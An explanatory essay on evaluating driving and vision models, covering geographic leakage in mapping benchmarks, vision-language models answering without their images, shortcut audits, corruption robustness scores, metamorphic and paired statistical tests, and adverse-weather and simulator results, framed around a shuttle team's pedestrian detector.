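Driving models can be tested on streets they saw in training, much as medical models can be tested on patients they saw in training. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined online mapping, in which a model draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around a car from its sensors. Researchers mostly trained and tested such models on two public datasets, nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, from six American cities. Neither dataset splits a single drive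 between training and test data, but the cars drove down the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2, 41.9% did.

Lilja and colleagues redivided the data by hand, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. Each set had its own streets but a similar mix of neighbourhoods and road features, and for nuScenes they could also match weather and time of day. They then retrained the published models. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds map elements and draws them in the right place. The best camera model on nuScenes, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When whole cities or districts were absent from training, MapTRv2 scored 21.4 on nuScenes.

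Two details suggest that the models had memorized streets. One model trained on the old split drew a side road that was not visible to any camera. When Lilja and colleagues used four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, MapTRv2 gained up to 24.9 points on the old split but at most 0.7 on the new one. The models ranked largely the same on both splits, but some design lessons from the old split did not hold on the new one. For example, training the model to estimate depth had appeared to help on the old split but made little difference on the new one.

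Mapping researchers have since begun to use the new split by default, as in *MapLightning* (2026). Newer models still show the gap. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial photographs, reports 84.4 mAP on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on the disjoint one.

The comparison is imperfect because the old and new splits use different test streets, and the new ones might be harder. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) avoided this problem in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, a study of end-to-end driving models. They found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark that scores a planned path from 0 to 100, lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a geographically disjoint one, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the one from the original split had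 often trained on other drives through the same places.

The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower without familiarity with the test locations. A fourth model, which received only the car's own motion, lost 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive lost the most, with a drop of 6.9 points at places where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The averages understate the effect on safety. DiffusionDrive's mean score fell from 87.5 to 81.4, but the share of scenes in which it scored zero, for example by leaving the road, nearly doubled from 5.4% to 10.6%.

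By contrast, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one driving model's score on a test that included computer-rendered views. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points there. The experiments used different models and scenes, so it is unclear whether rendered views remove the advantage of familiar places.

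The evidence is also weaker for pedestrians than for kerbs. *MapLightning* keeps the original nuScenes split for object detection because moving objects, unlike lane lines, don't persist from one drive to the next. That is reasonable, but in Poh and colleagues' nuScenes experiment, a model's detection score also fell from 41.8 on the original split to 32.8 on the disjoint one. The two splits used different test streets, so the drop may have another cause.

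Switching to a disjoint split takes a lot of work. The NAVSIM team can't simply delete the overlapping scenes, because only about 1,260 of 12,146 would remain. Someone has to redraw the split and retrain every model, and the new scores can't be compared with published ones. The mix of cities also changes, with Las Vegas supplying 33.5% of the original test scenes and 55.6% of the new ones.

If the shuttle team claims that its detector works on the one loop its vehicle will ever drive, it can fairly test on new recordings of that loop without such a split. But a model that has memorized the road will be wrong when someone moves a kerb. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a dataset with a set of scenes in which the road changed after mapping. The university could create similar scenes with a few temporary barriers.

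### Public questions and overused tests

A team that trains its own detector can search the training data for test items, but it can't do this for a large vision-language model whose maker keeps the data private. Such models learn from text and images gathered across the web, where public benchmarks end up, answers included. The available evidence that a model has learned from a benchmark is indirect. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the instructions named the benchmark. The names contain no medical information, so the model had probably learned something about those sets of questions.

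The safest remedy is to test on unpublished pictures, preferably taken after the model's release. But outsiders then can't check the questions, and the team has to keep making new ones if its results or examples leak.

Models that have been repeatedly tuned against one test set also need to be tested on fresh data, but the rebuilt ImageNet shows how hard it is to make a new test equivalent to the old one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy on it mainly to harder photographs rather than tuning. They saw the same pattern on a rebuilt CIFAR-10, where models lost between 3 and 15 percentage points and the better models lost less.

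To match new photographs to the old ones, the researchers asked about ten paid workers per image whether it showed the named category, and used the share who said yes as a measure of how clear the picture was. They then built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set matched to ImageNet's clarity and by 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, but rose by 2.1 points on the clearest images. The choice of photographs alone therefore changed the score by about 14 points.

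Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a flaw in the matching. Some of the new photographs looked as clear as ImageNet's only because their ten workers happened to agree. Engstrom and colleagues compare them to fair coins that happen to land heads ten times in a row and look like trick coins until someone tosses them again. When they asked 40 new workers about each image, agreement averaged 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for this flaw, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

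A shuttle team that collects a second set of rainy-night images could mismatch it in the same way and blame overfitting for a lower score caused by worse visibility. After it has finished choosing the new images, the team should have people rate them together with the old ones, in mixed order. It would be easier to set aside a random part of the original collection before development starts and score the final model on it once. The team then can't train on those images or use them as a fresh test again.

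### Taking the picture away

Even if a dataset has no copies and no shared patients or streets, a model may be able to score well without using the object. Vangala and colleagues tested for this with a classifier that received only the dimensions, size and compression settings of each file, not the image. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as ResNet networks that received the scans. The collection combines several sources with different shares of tumours, so knowing a scan's source is nearly enough to predict its label. A high score on this collection is therefore no evidence that the networks recognised tumours. The result doesn't prove that they used the source, because they never received the file data.

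Poh and colleagues' model without sensors plays the same role in driving. Given only the car's own motion, it scored 64 out of 100 on scenes where the models with sensors scored 81 to 93. Much of ordinary driving is continuing as before, so a model without sensors can earn many of the points on a benchmark full of such driving.

With vision-language models, a tester can ask the same question with and without its picture. Asadi and colleagues did this with four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They left out the images and changed nothing else, so the text still referred to a picture. They then calculated a mirage-score:

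*mirage-score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images*

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with images and 60% without. Its mirage-score is 60/80 = 0.75. But guessing gives 25%, which inflates both figures. Subtracting it from each gives:

*chance-corrected ratio = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55 = 0.64*

Without images, the model keeps 64% of its above-chance score. Correcting for chance matters most when questions have few answer options. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and 50%, the chance rate, without them has a mirage-score of 0.63, but its corrected ratio is zero.

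Without images, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for the six benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. These figures are not corrected for chance, and one of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions. Asadi and colleagues stress that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a model that scores 45% with images and 25% by guessing without them would also meet this condition.

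The models' written answers are harder to dismiss. Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for an answer that describes a picture nobody supplied, with no sign of doubt. They asked models 200 questions about absent images, in 20 categories, and the average mirage rate was above 60%. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Asked about a brain scan that wasn't supplied, Gemini-3-Pro reported a large stroke. In a hospital, a failed upload could produce a report like that. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on a much larger set of questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that cut the rate from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the trained models also refused some questions whose images were fine.

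Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model that can't process images, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test, it outscored all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The training gave it an advantage, because neither the radiologists nor, as far as the comparison shows, the large models had trained on that many questions from the same source. But the training could only have helped if the wording of the questions and options gave answers away.

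Benchmark designers have long tried to remove such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This screen may be too weak. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 that instruction, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5. They suggest that a model answering as if it had the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They did not test this explanation directly, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the difference in wording could have affected the scores. A tester should run both versions and use the higher score.

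Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With three models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. The share answerable from the text could be smaller, because luck alone would remove about half. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so low scores on them are partly a product of the selection. GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on one benchmark. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Asking each question several times without the image, and removing only those that a model reliably gets right, would discard fewer good questions.

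### Whether to blame the benchmark or the model

The same models can look dependent on images in one benchmark and indifferent to them in another. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research, removed the images from two sets of diagnostic questions, named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
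|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

Without the images, GPT-4o lost 29.6 points on one question set but only 1.0 on the JAMA questions. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the questions. The JAMA questions evidently describe the patient so fully that the image adds little, and a good doctor could also answer many of them without it. High accuracy without images therefore counts against the benchmark before the model. It shows that the text contains the answer, but not what the model does when it has the image.

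A large drop also needs careful interpretation, because a model can lose accuracy by refusing to answer. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 points, and that of three other models fell by 2.4 to 8.5 points. Much of GPT-4o's drop came from refusals, which are correct when the image is missing but are little evidence of how well the model reads images. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

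To learn about the model, Gu and colleagues had clinicians pick 175 NEJM items that nobody should be able to answer without the image. The question was often just "What is the diagnosis?" with five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with images and 37.7% without, where chance is 20%. After subtracting chance from both scores, the ratio of the score without images to the score with them is 0.38. That is much lower than the raw scores on the full set would suggest, but still above zero.

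They traced part of the remainder to the answer options. When they replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, exactly what guessing would give. Its earlier accuracy had depended on the original set of options, perhaps because it had memorised published questions or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together. With images, the same replacement raised accuracy to 90.9%, since the wrong options were now easy to rule out. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images by 5.7 points, which is only ten of the 175 questions, though other models' scores also fell.

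In their most telling test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They read this as brittle reliance on learned pairings of pictures and answers, but concede that the new images may be harder. GPT-5 did use the picture often, though not reliably enough to trust. If it had ignored pictures altogether, it would have repeated its old answers, which were right for the old image 83% of the time, and could have scored no more than about 17% after the swap.

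No one could have learned this from the ordinary score or from reading the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when the image is present, the output alone doesn't show whether the model used it. Whether the benchmark is leaky or the model fails the swap, the original score is no longer evidence of perception. A leaky benchmark needs better questions, while failing the swap means the team needs a different model or further training.

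### Hiding and moving the object

A pedestrian detector has no question text to exploit, but it can exploit the rest of the picture. The shuttle team can test this by editing images in which the detector found a pedestrian:

| Edit | Detector that responds to the person | Detector that responds to the surroundings | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the person out | Box disappears | Box often stays | Paint out an equal patch of pavement |
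| Keep the person, blank the rest | Box stays | Box often disappears | Repeat with several plain backgrounds |
| Move the person to another scene | Box stays | Box often disappears | Cut the person out and paste them back in place |

The controls are needed because an edit changes more than the team intends. Pasting a person onto a new background leaves edges, and the detector might react to those. If the detector also misses the person when the team pastes them back where they were in the original image, the new background isn't the cause.

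Tests on edited images can mislead, as Li and Oluwadare's work on brain scans shows. When they hid the tumour, their networks still named its type with 80% to 93% balanced accuracy. When they showed only the tumour, accuracy was 36% to 48%, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The networks had never trained on mostly black images, and may have failed on the isolated tumours for that reason alone. The surroundings also contain legitimate information, since they show where in the head the tumour lies. The results justify further investigation, but they don't establish that the networks ignored tumours or show which cue they used.

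Removing real images that contain a suspect cue from the test set avoids the problem of unnatural edits. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain when the X-ray is taken, so a model can detect the tube instead of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large X-ray collections fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. This matters for a system that sorts urgent cases, because untreated patients need it most. Excluding images also makes the test set smaller and may leave it with milder cases.

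A more open-ended method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular cue first. Carter and colleagues covered up an image piece by piece until they had the smallest part that still produced a confident answer. According to MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, networks trained on CIFAR-10 stayed confident with 95% of the image gone, and what remained meant nothing to people. The researchers call this overinterpretation. They attribute it more to the datasets than to the networks, because the meaningless fragments predict the right label in both training and test images, which is also why accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. For a stop-sign detector, the smallest sufficient part should come from the sign. If it is a tree branch, the team has found a shortcut before the detector is used in a car.

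### What saliency maps can add

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with very high reported accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated how such models worked and, according to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, found that the models relied on hospital-specific markers instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

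*Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes an investigation of this kind that combined explanation methods with generative networks. Explanation methods include saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced the output. Generative networks can produce altered versions of an X-ray to show which changes go with a change of diagnosis. An obvious fix is to give the model only the lung region of each image. This removes markers in the corners, but differences in exposure or resolution between hospitals remain in the lung pixels.

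A saliency map can suggest which features a model may be relying on. If it highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray, the team knows to test that letter, which would have taken a long time to find by masking regions at random. To show that the model depends on the letter, the team still has to cover it, or move it to a healthy patient's X-ray, and find that the diagnosis changes.

A reassuring heat map is much weaker evidence than one that exposes a shortcut. Heat over the lungs in an X-ray shows which pixels influenced the model but not why, so the model might be responding to the film's exposure. A map also can't isolate a cue that is spread over the whole image. If a model relies on the traces of resizing that Saleknia and Sabokrou found throughout web images, its map may still be brightest on the object. A shuttle supplier who shows the university a dozen heat maps centred on pedestrians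 has therefore not ruled out a shortcut.

Vision-language models explain their answers in writing, and these explanations are even easier to over-trust. In one of Felizzi and colleagues' cases, GPT-5-mini had to identify round spots on a chest X-ray. Given a blank image instead of the X-ray, it described the spots as regularly distributed and lying on the skin, and correctly answered that they were electrodes.

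## Changing one condition at a time

Once the audits suggest that a detector responds to the person in the picture, the team can look for conditions that stop it from doing so. The shuttle's detector missed 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% on rainy nights, but those figures don't show that rain or darkness caused the misses. On rainy nights, people may also wear darker coats, carry umbrellas and cross in other places. In a controlled stress test, the tester changes one factor in a scene and keeps everything else fixed. If the detector finds the person in the original scene but not in the altered one, the tester can attribute the miss to the change.

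The night-time braking tests with reflective clothing changed one condition at a time. Few teams can afford thousands of such runs, so most controlled tests alter images or simulated scenes instead.

| Way of changing the condition | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption: software adds noise, blur or fog to a recorded image | Thousands of exact pairs at almost no cost, and the old labels still apply | The effect may look unlike anything a camera records |
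| Real bad weather: cameras record in rain, snow, fog or darkness | Real glare, spray and droplets on the lens | Images are scarce, and the scene usually changes along with the weather |
| Rendered or simulated scene | The tester can block a road or send a child into it without danger | The model may react to the artificial look of the scene |
| Staged physical test | It includes the real sensor and, on a track, the brakes | Each run is slow and costly, so there are few of them |

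### Scoring synthetic corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for the cheapest of these tests. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The result, ImageNet-C, is 75 altered versions of one test set. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If *E_s,c(f)* is the error rate of model *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is:

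*CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)*

The average over the 15 corruptions was 76.7% for ResNet-50, against 100% for AlexNet by definition. A second formula subtracts each model's error on clean images, so that it measures only how much worse the model gets:

*relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s (E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)) / Σ_s (E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet))*

By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

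Suppose the shuttle team compares a new detector with its old one in synthetic fog, using the old one as the yardstick. These are the miss rates:

| Detector | Clear | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 16% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| New | 5% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 70% |

The new detector's corruption error is 150/200 = 75%, which looks like a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is (150 − 25)/(200 − 80) = 104%, which looks like a slight decline. In the thickest fog, the new detector misses 70% of pedestrians, ten percentage points more than the old one, but neither number shows this. An average over severities is useful for ranking models, but a safety team needs to check every level against its pass mark.

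An average can obscure large losses in published results too. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 vision-language models with 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. Qwen3-VL-4B's average loss of accuracy on the MMBench benchmark works out at about 2 points, but its worst loss was 26.3 points.

The severity labels were also a poor guide to how much a corruption lowered scores. On average across nine models, the strongest darkening lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while the mildest "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Stronger glass blur did less harm than mild glass blur. A team therefore can't test only the strongest level and assume that the milder ones are safe. Some of the smaller reversals, where a stronger corruption did less harm than a milder one, could be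 due to chance, because the scores depend on 869 questions in one benchmark and 532 in the other. Saxena and colleagues argue that their fixed random seeds rule out sampling variation, but fixed seeds remove only the randomness in the corruption.

### Realistic fog, and fog the model has seen before

ImageNet's photographs carry no information about distance, so the fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern over the whole picture. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. When the distances in a scene are known, software can render this with the Koschmieder model:

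*pixel in fog = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e^(−β × distance)*

With β at 0.05 per metre, a person 12 metres away keeps 55% of their contrast and a person 60 metres away keeps 5%. Sakaridis and colleagues used this model to turn clear street scenes into the Foggy Cityscapes dataset. The rendered fog is much closer to what a driver sees, but the model assumes fog is evenly spread and leaves out droplets on the lens and glow around headlights. A detector may fail in rendered fog but work in real fog, or the reverse.

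A supplier can also make a corruption test meaningless by training the model on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and to say so if they did. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on clear images had the lowest scores in synthetic fog and varied most with its density. Adding some foggy images to the training data brought most of the improvement, and raising their share further made less difference. Such training is worthwhile if it also helps in real fog, but a high score on the same synthetic fog doesn't show that it does, and is no evidence of how the model will perform in sleet. Earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich review found that training on one type of blur was not enough to cope with others. The shuttle team should ask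 which effects the supplier used in training and test with different ones.

### Tests that need no new labels

Corrupting a labelled image is convenient because the label still applies. Most of what a shuttle's cameras record has no labels, though, and labelling it is expensive. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking a relation between two outputs instead of checking either output against the truth. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a video played forwards and then backwards, in which an object recogniser should find the same objects. In general, if *T* is the change to the input and *g* is the change that should follow in the output, the test is:

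*f(T(x)) = g(f(x))*

If the brightness changes slightly, *g* does nothing, so the boxes should stay where they are. If the image is mirrored, *g* mirrors the boxes. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), on vehicles that share sensor data, uses relations for adding and removing objects. The system must detect an inserted object, stop reporting a deleted one, and leave its other correct detections unchanged.

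In 2018, testers applied a relation of this kind to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They added 1,000 random lidar points to frames that normally held more than 100,000. The new points were in the air outside the drivable area, so they should never have made an obstacle on the road disappear. Without labeling any obstacles, the testers found that the software detected fewer of them than before in 335 of 1,000 frames.

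Requiring exactly the same output would produce many false alarms, because boxes shift slightly with almost any change. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes* therefore allows some deviation. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into four sizes, counts only the two largest as violations, and lets people who know the application set the limits. On the shuttle, a box can move by three centimetres without consequence, but it matters if the box vanishes or moves a person from the shuttle's path to the pavement.

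The relation itself can also be wrong. Saxena and colleagues found that mirroring the pictures lowered models' scores on MMBench by 6.9 points, but they kept the original questions and answers. If a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, so part of that drop may not be error. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, causes the same problem for questions about colour. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system in which language models derive relations from traffic rules and a separate step checks that each relation applies to the scene. Relations written by hand need the same check.

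Simple changes are often enough to cause violations. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026), resizing the image, with no other change, produced the highest violation rate for one model, BLIP, at 38.1%. A team should still keep some labelled tests, because a detector that never reports anyone gives the same answer at every brightness and so passes every brightness test.

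### Counting the pairs that changed

Suppose the shuttle team renders 200 daytime scenes again at dusk and runs the detector on both versions. In 18 pairs it misses the person only at dusk, and in 3 pairs it misses them only by day. The other 179 pairs have the same result both times. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, call a newly caused error a harmful flip and a newly avoided one a correction. The drop in accuracy is the difference between the two:

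*net drop = (harmful flips − corrections) / pairs = (18 − 3) / 200 = 7.5 percentage points*

To see whether chance could explain the drop, the team can use the exact McNemar test, which considers only the 21 pairs whose result changed. If dusk made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of 3 or fewer heads in 21 tosses is:

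*(1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330) / 2²¹ = 1,562 / 2,097,152 = 0.00074*

Doubling this probability, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.0015, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. The size of the drop is less certain, with an approximate 95% interval from 3 to 12 points.

Pairing the images makes the effect of dusk easier to detect. Suppose the detector misses the person in both versions of 60 other pairs, for a total of 63 misses by day and 78 at dusk. If the team had not recorded which images were paired, it would have had to compare 63 of 200 with 78 of 200 as separate samples. That comparison gives a p-value of about 0.12, and the team might have concluded that dusk was harmless.

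The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but 200 frames from ten recordings are not. A team that tries many conditions will also find some "significant" drops by luck. With 20 conditions, a cautious correction multiplies each p-value by 20, which would raise this one to 0.03. The team should report the 18 and the 3 separately as well as the difference, because detecting three more people at dusk doesn't reduce the danger to the 18 the detector now misses.

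### Detectors in real bad weather

Images of real weather avoid the problem of unrealistic effects, but other things on the street usually change along with the weather. Test sets can also be tiny. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of separate confidence thresholds for each kind of weather, notes that the Foggy Driving dataset has 101 images of real fog.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from one driving dataset, BDD100K. They tested them on a clear part of that dataset and on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another, ACDC. The score is mAP, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The table gives each detector's clear-weather score and its relative fall in the other conditions:

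| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

The near-zero falls in fog are suspicious. YOLO11m's score for buses rose from 62.3 in clear weather to 69.3 in fog, and fog doesn't make buses easier to see. The foggy images come from different streets and cameras, and they contain only 23 buses. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of weather with that of switching datasets, although Mahin and colleagues describe their design as isolating the effect of the environment. Scoring clear images from ACDC the same way would have helped to separate the two effects. Some of the largest changes are also based on very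 few objects. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91% at night, but there were only 22 trucks.

The figures for people are more reliable because the night images contain 829 of them. YOLO11m missed 45% of the labelled people in clear daylight and 64% at night. Neither miss rate would be acceptable on a shuttle, though many people in driving datasets are too far away to matter to a slow vehicle.

Mahin and colleagues rank Faster R-CNN as the most robust detector because it kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m had the higher average score in bad conditions, at 50.9 against 45.0. As with relative corruption error, a model can look robust on this measure because it started with a lower score.

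*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) compares SAM3, a large pretrained model that finds objects named in a text prompt, with two standard detectors: YOLOv8, which is fast enough for use in a car, and Co-DETR, which is larger and slower. The researchers drove four types of route in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light, and labelled 30 images from each combination. SAM3 averaged 56.1 mAP, Co-DETR 53.2 and YOLOv8 34.2. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above because this mAP averages over stricter overlap requirements.

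SAM3's lead over Co-DETR comes almost entirely from unlit roads, where SAM3 averaged 45.0, Co-DETR 30.9 and YOLOv8 25.5. In the other conditions, SAM3 and Co-DETR averaged nearly the same, at 58.4 and 57.7. Across all 24 combinations, SAM3 scored higher than Co-DETR in 12 and lower in 12. All three models did worst on the unlit highway, where SAM3 scored 26.8 and YOLOv8 12.9.

These images aren't matched pairs either. The researchers tested ordinary good light only on the campus route, where SAM3 scored 49.6 in good light and 68.9 in fog, so the foggy images must have contained easier objects. The study is therefore better evidence about which detector does best on the same images than about how much each kind of weather lowers scores.

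Gohari and colleagues consider SAM3 too slow to run in a car, so they used it to label the rest of their recordings and retrained YOLOv8 on those labels. YOLOv8's average rose from 34.2 to 50.2. The training data excluded the 750 test images, but both came from the same recordings, sampled every half second. Many test images therefore probably closely resembled a training image, and the gain on new roads could be smaller.

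### Whether large pretrained models have narrowed the gap

Large pretrained models do better on degraded images than older or smaller ones. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision model trained without human labels, reports the best results on ImageNet-C among the models it compares. When *ICM* (2026) put DINOv3 into an existing method for adapting from clear streets to bad weather, the method became a much stronger baseline. In *ActiveSAM* (2026), under four corruptions at the highest severity, two methods built on SAM3 stayed far ahead of two built on CLIP, an earlier model that links images and text.

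These comparisons mostly show higher scores in bad conditions. They provide less evidence about whether the gap between good and bad conditions has shrunk, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative measure was meant to capture. Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to shrink it. Saxena and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy on MMBench in 3.8% of settings. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks that found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness.

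Darkness remains the hardest common condition. In *LiDSeg* (2026), a model fine-tuned on labelled images of all four ACDC conditions still did worst at night. In *GIFT* (2026), most of the compared detectors failed severely on rainy nights. Results from newer models are therefore least reassuring for the shuttle's worst slice.

### Matched drives in a simulator

The paired design also works for whole drives. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, used it in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They built 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road with the same traffic settings. One is an ordinary CARLA route, and the other adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes, such as a deer crossing instead of a pedestrian or a car parked at an odd angle. The researchers drove every route three times with each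 of seven models that had learned to drive from data. These are the success rates:

| Model | What it receives | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
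| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to each model's ordinary rate, or about 15 percentage points. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's data completed 95.3% of the changed routes, which shows that they were drivable. SimLingo had the second-largest fall even though it contains a pretrained vision-language model.

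Gerstenecker and colleagues analyzed the four strongest models more closely, combining success rate and driving score into one figure from 0 to 100. This figure fell by only 7.2% when the models had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, but by 33.6% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle and by 53.6% when they had to do something rare in their training, such as wait at a closed road.

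In the closed-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked every lane, and the car had to wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%, even though it received the exact position of every object. TransFuser++'s score fell least, by 26.7%, but in one run it correctly detected the vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. Better perception would not have prevented that crash, and testing the detector alone would not have revealed the problem.

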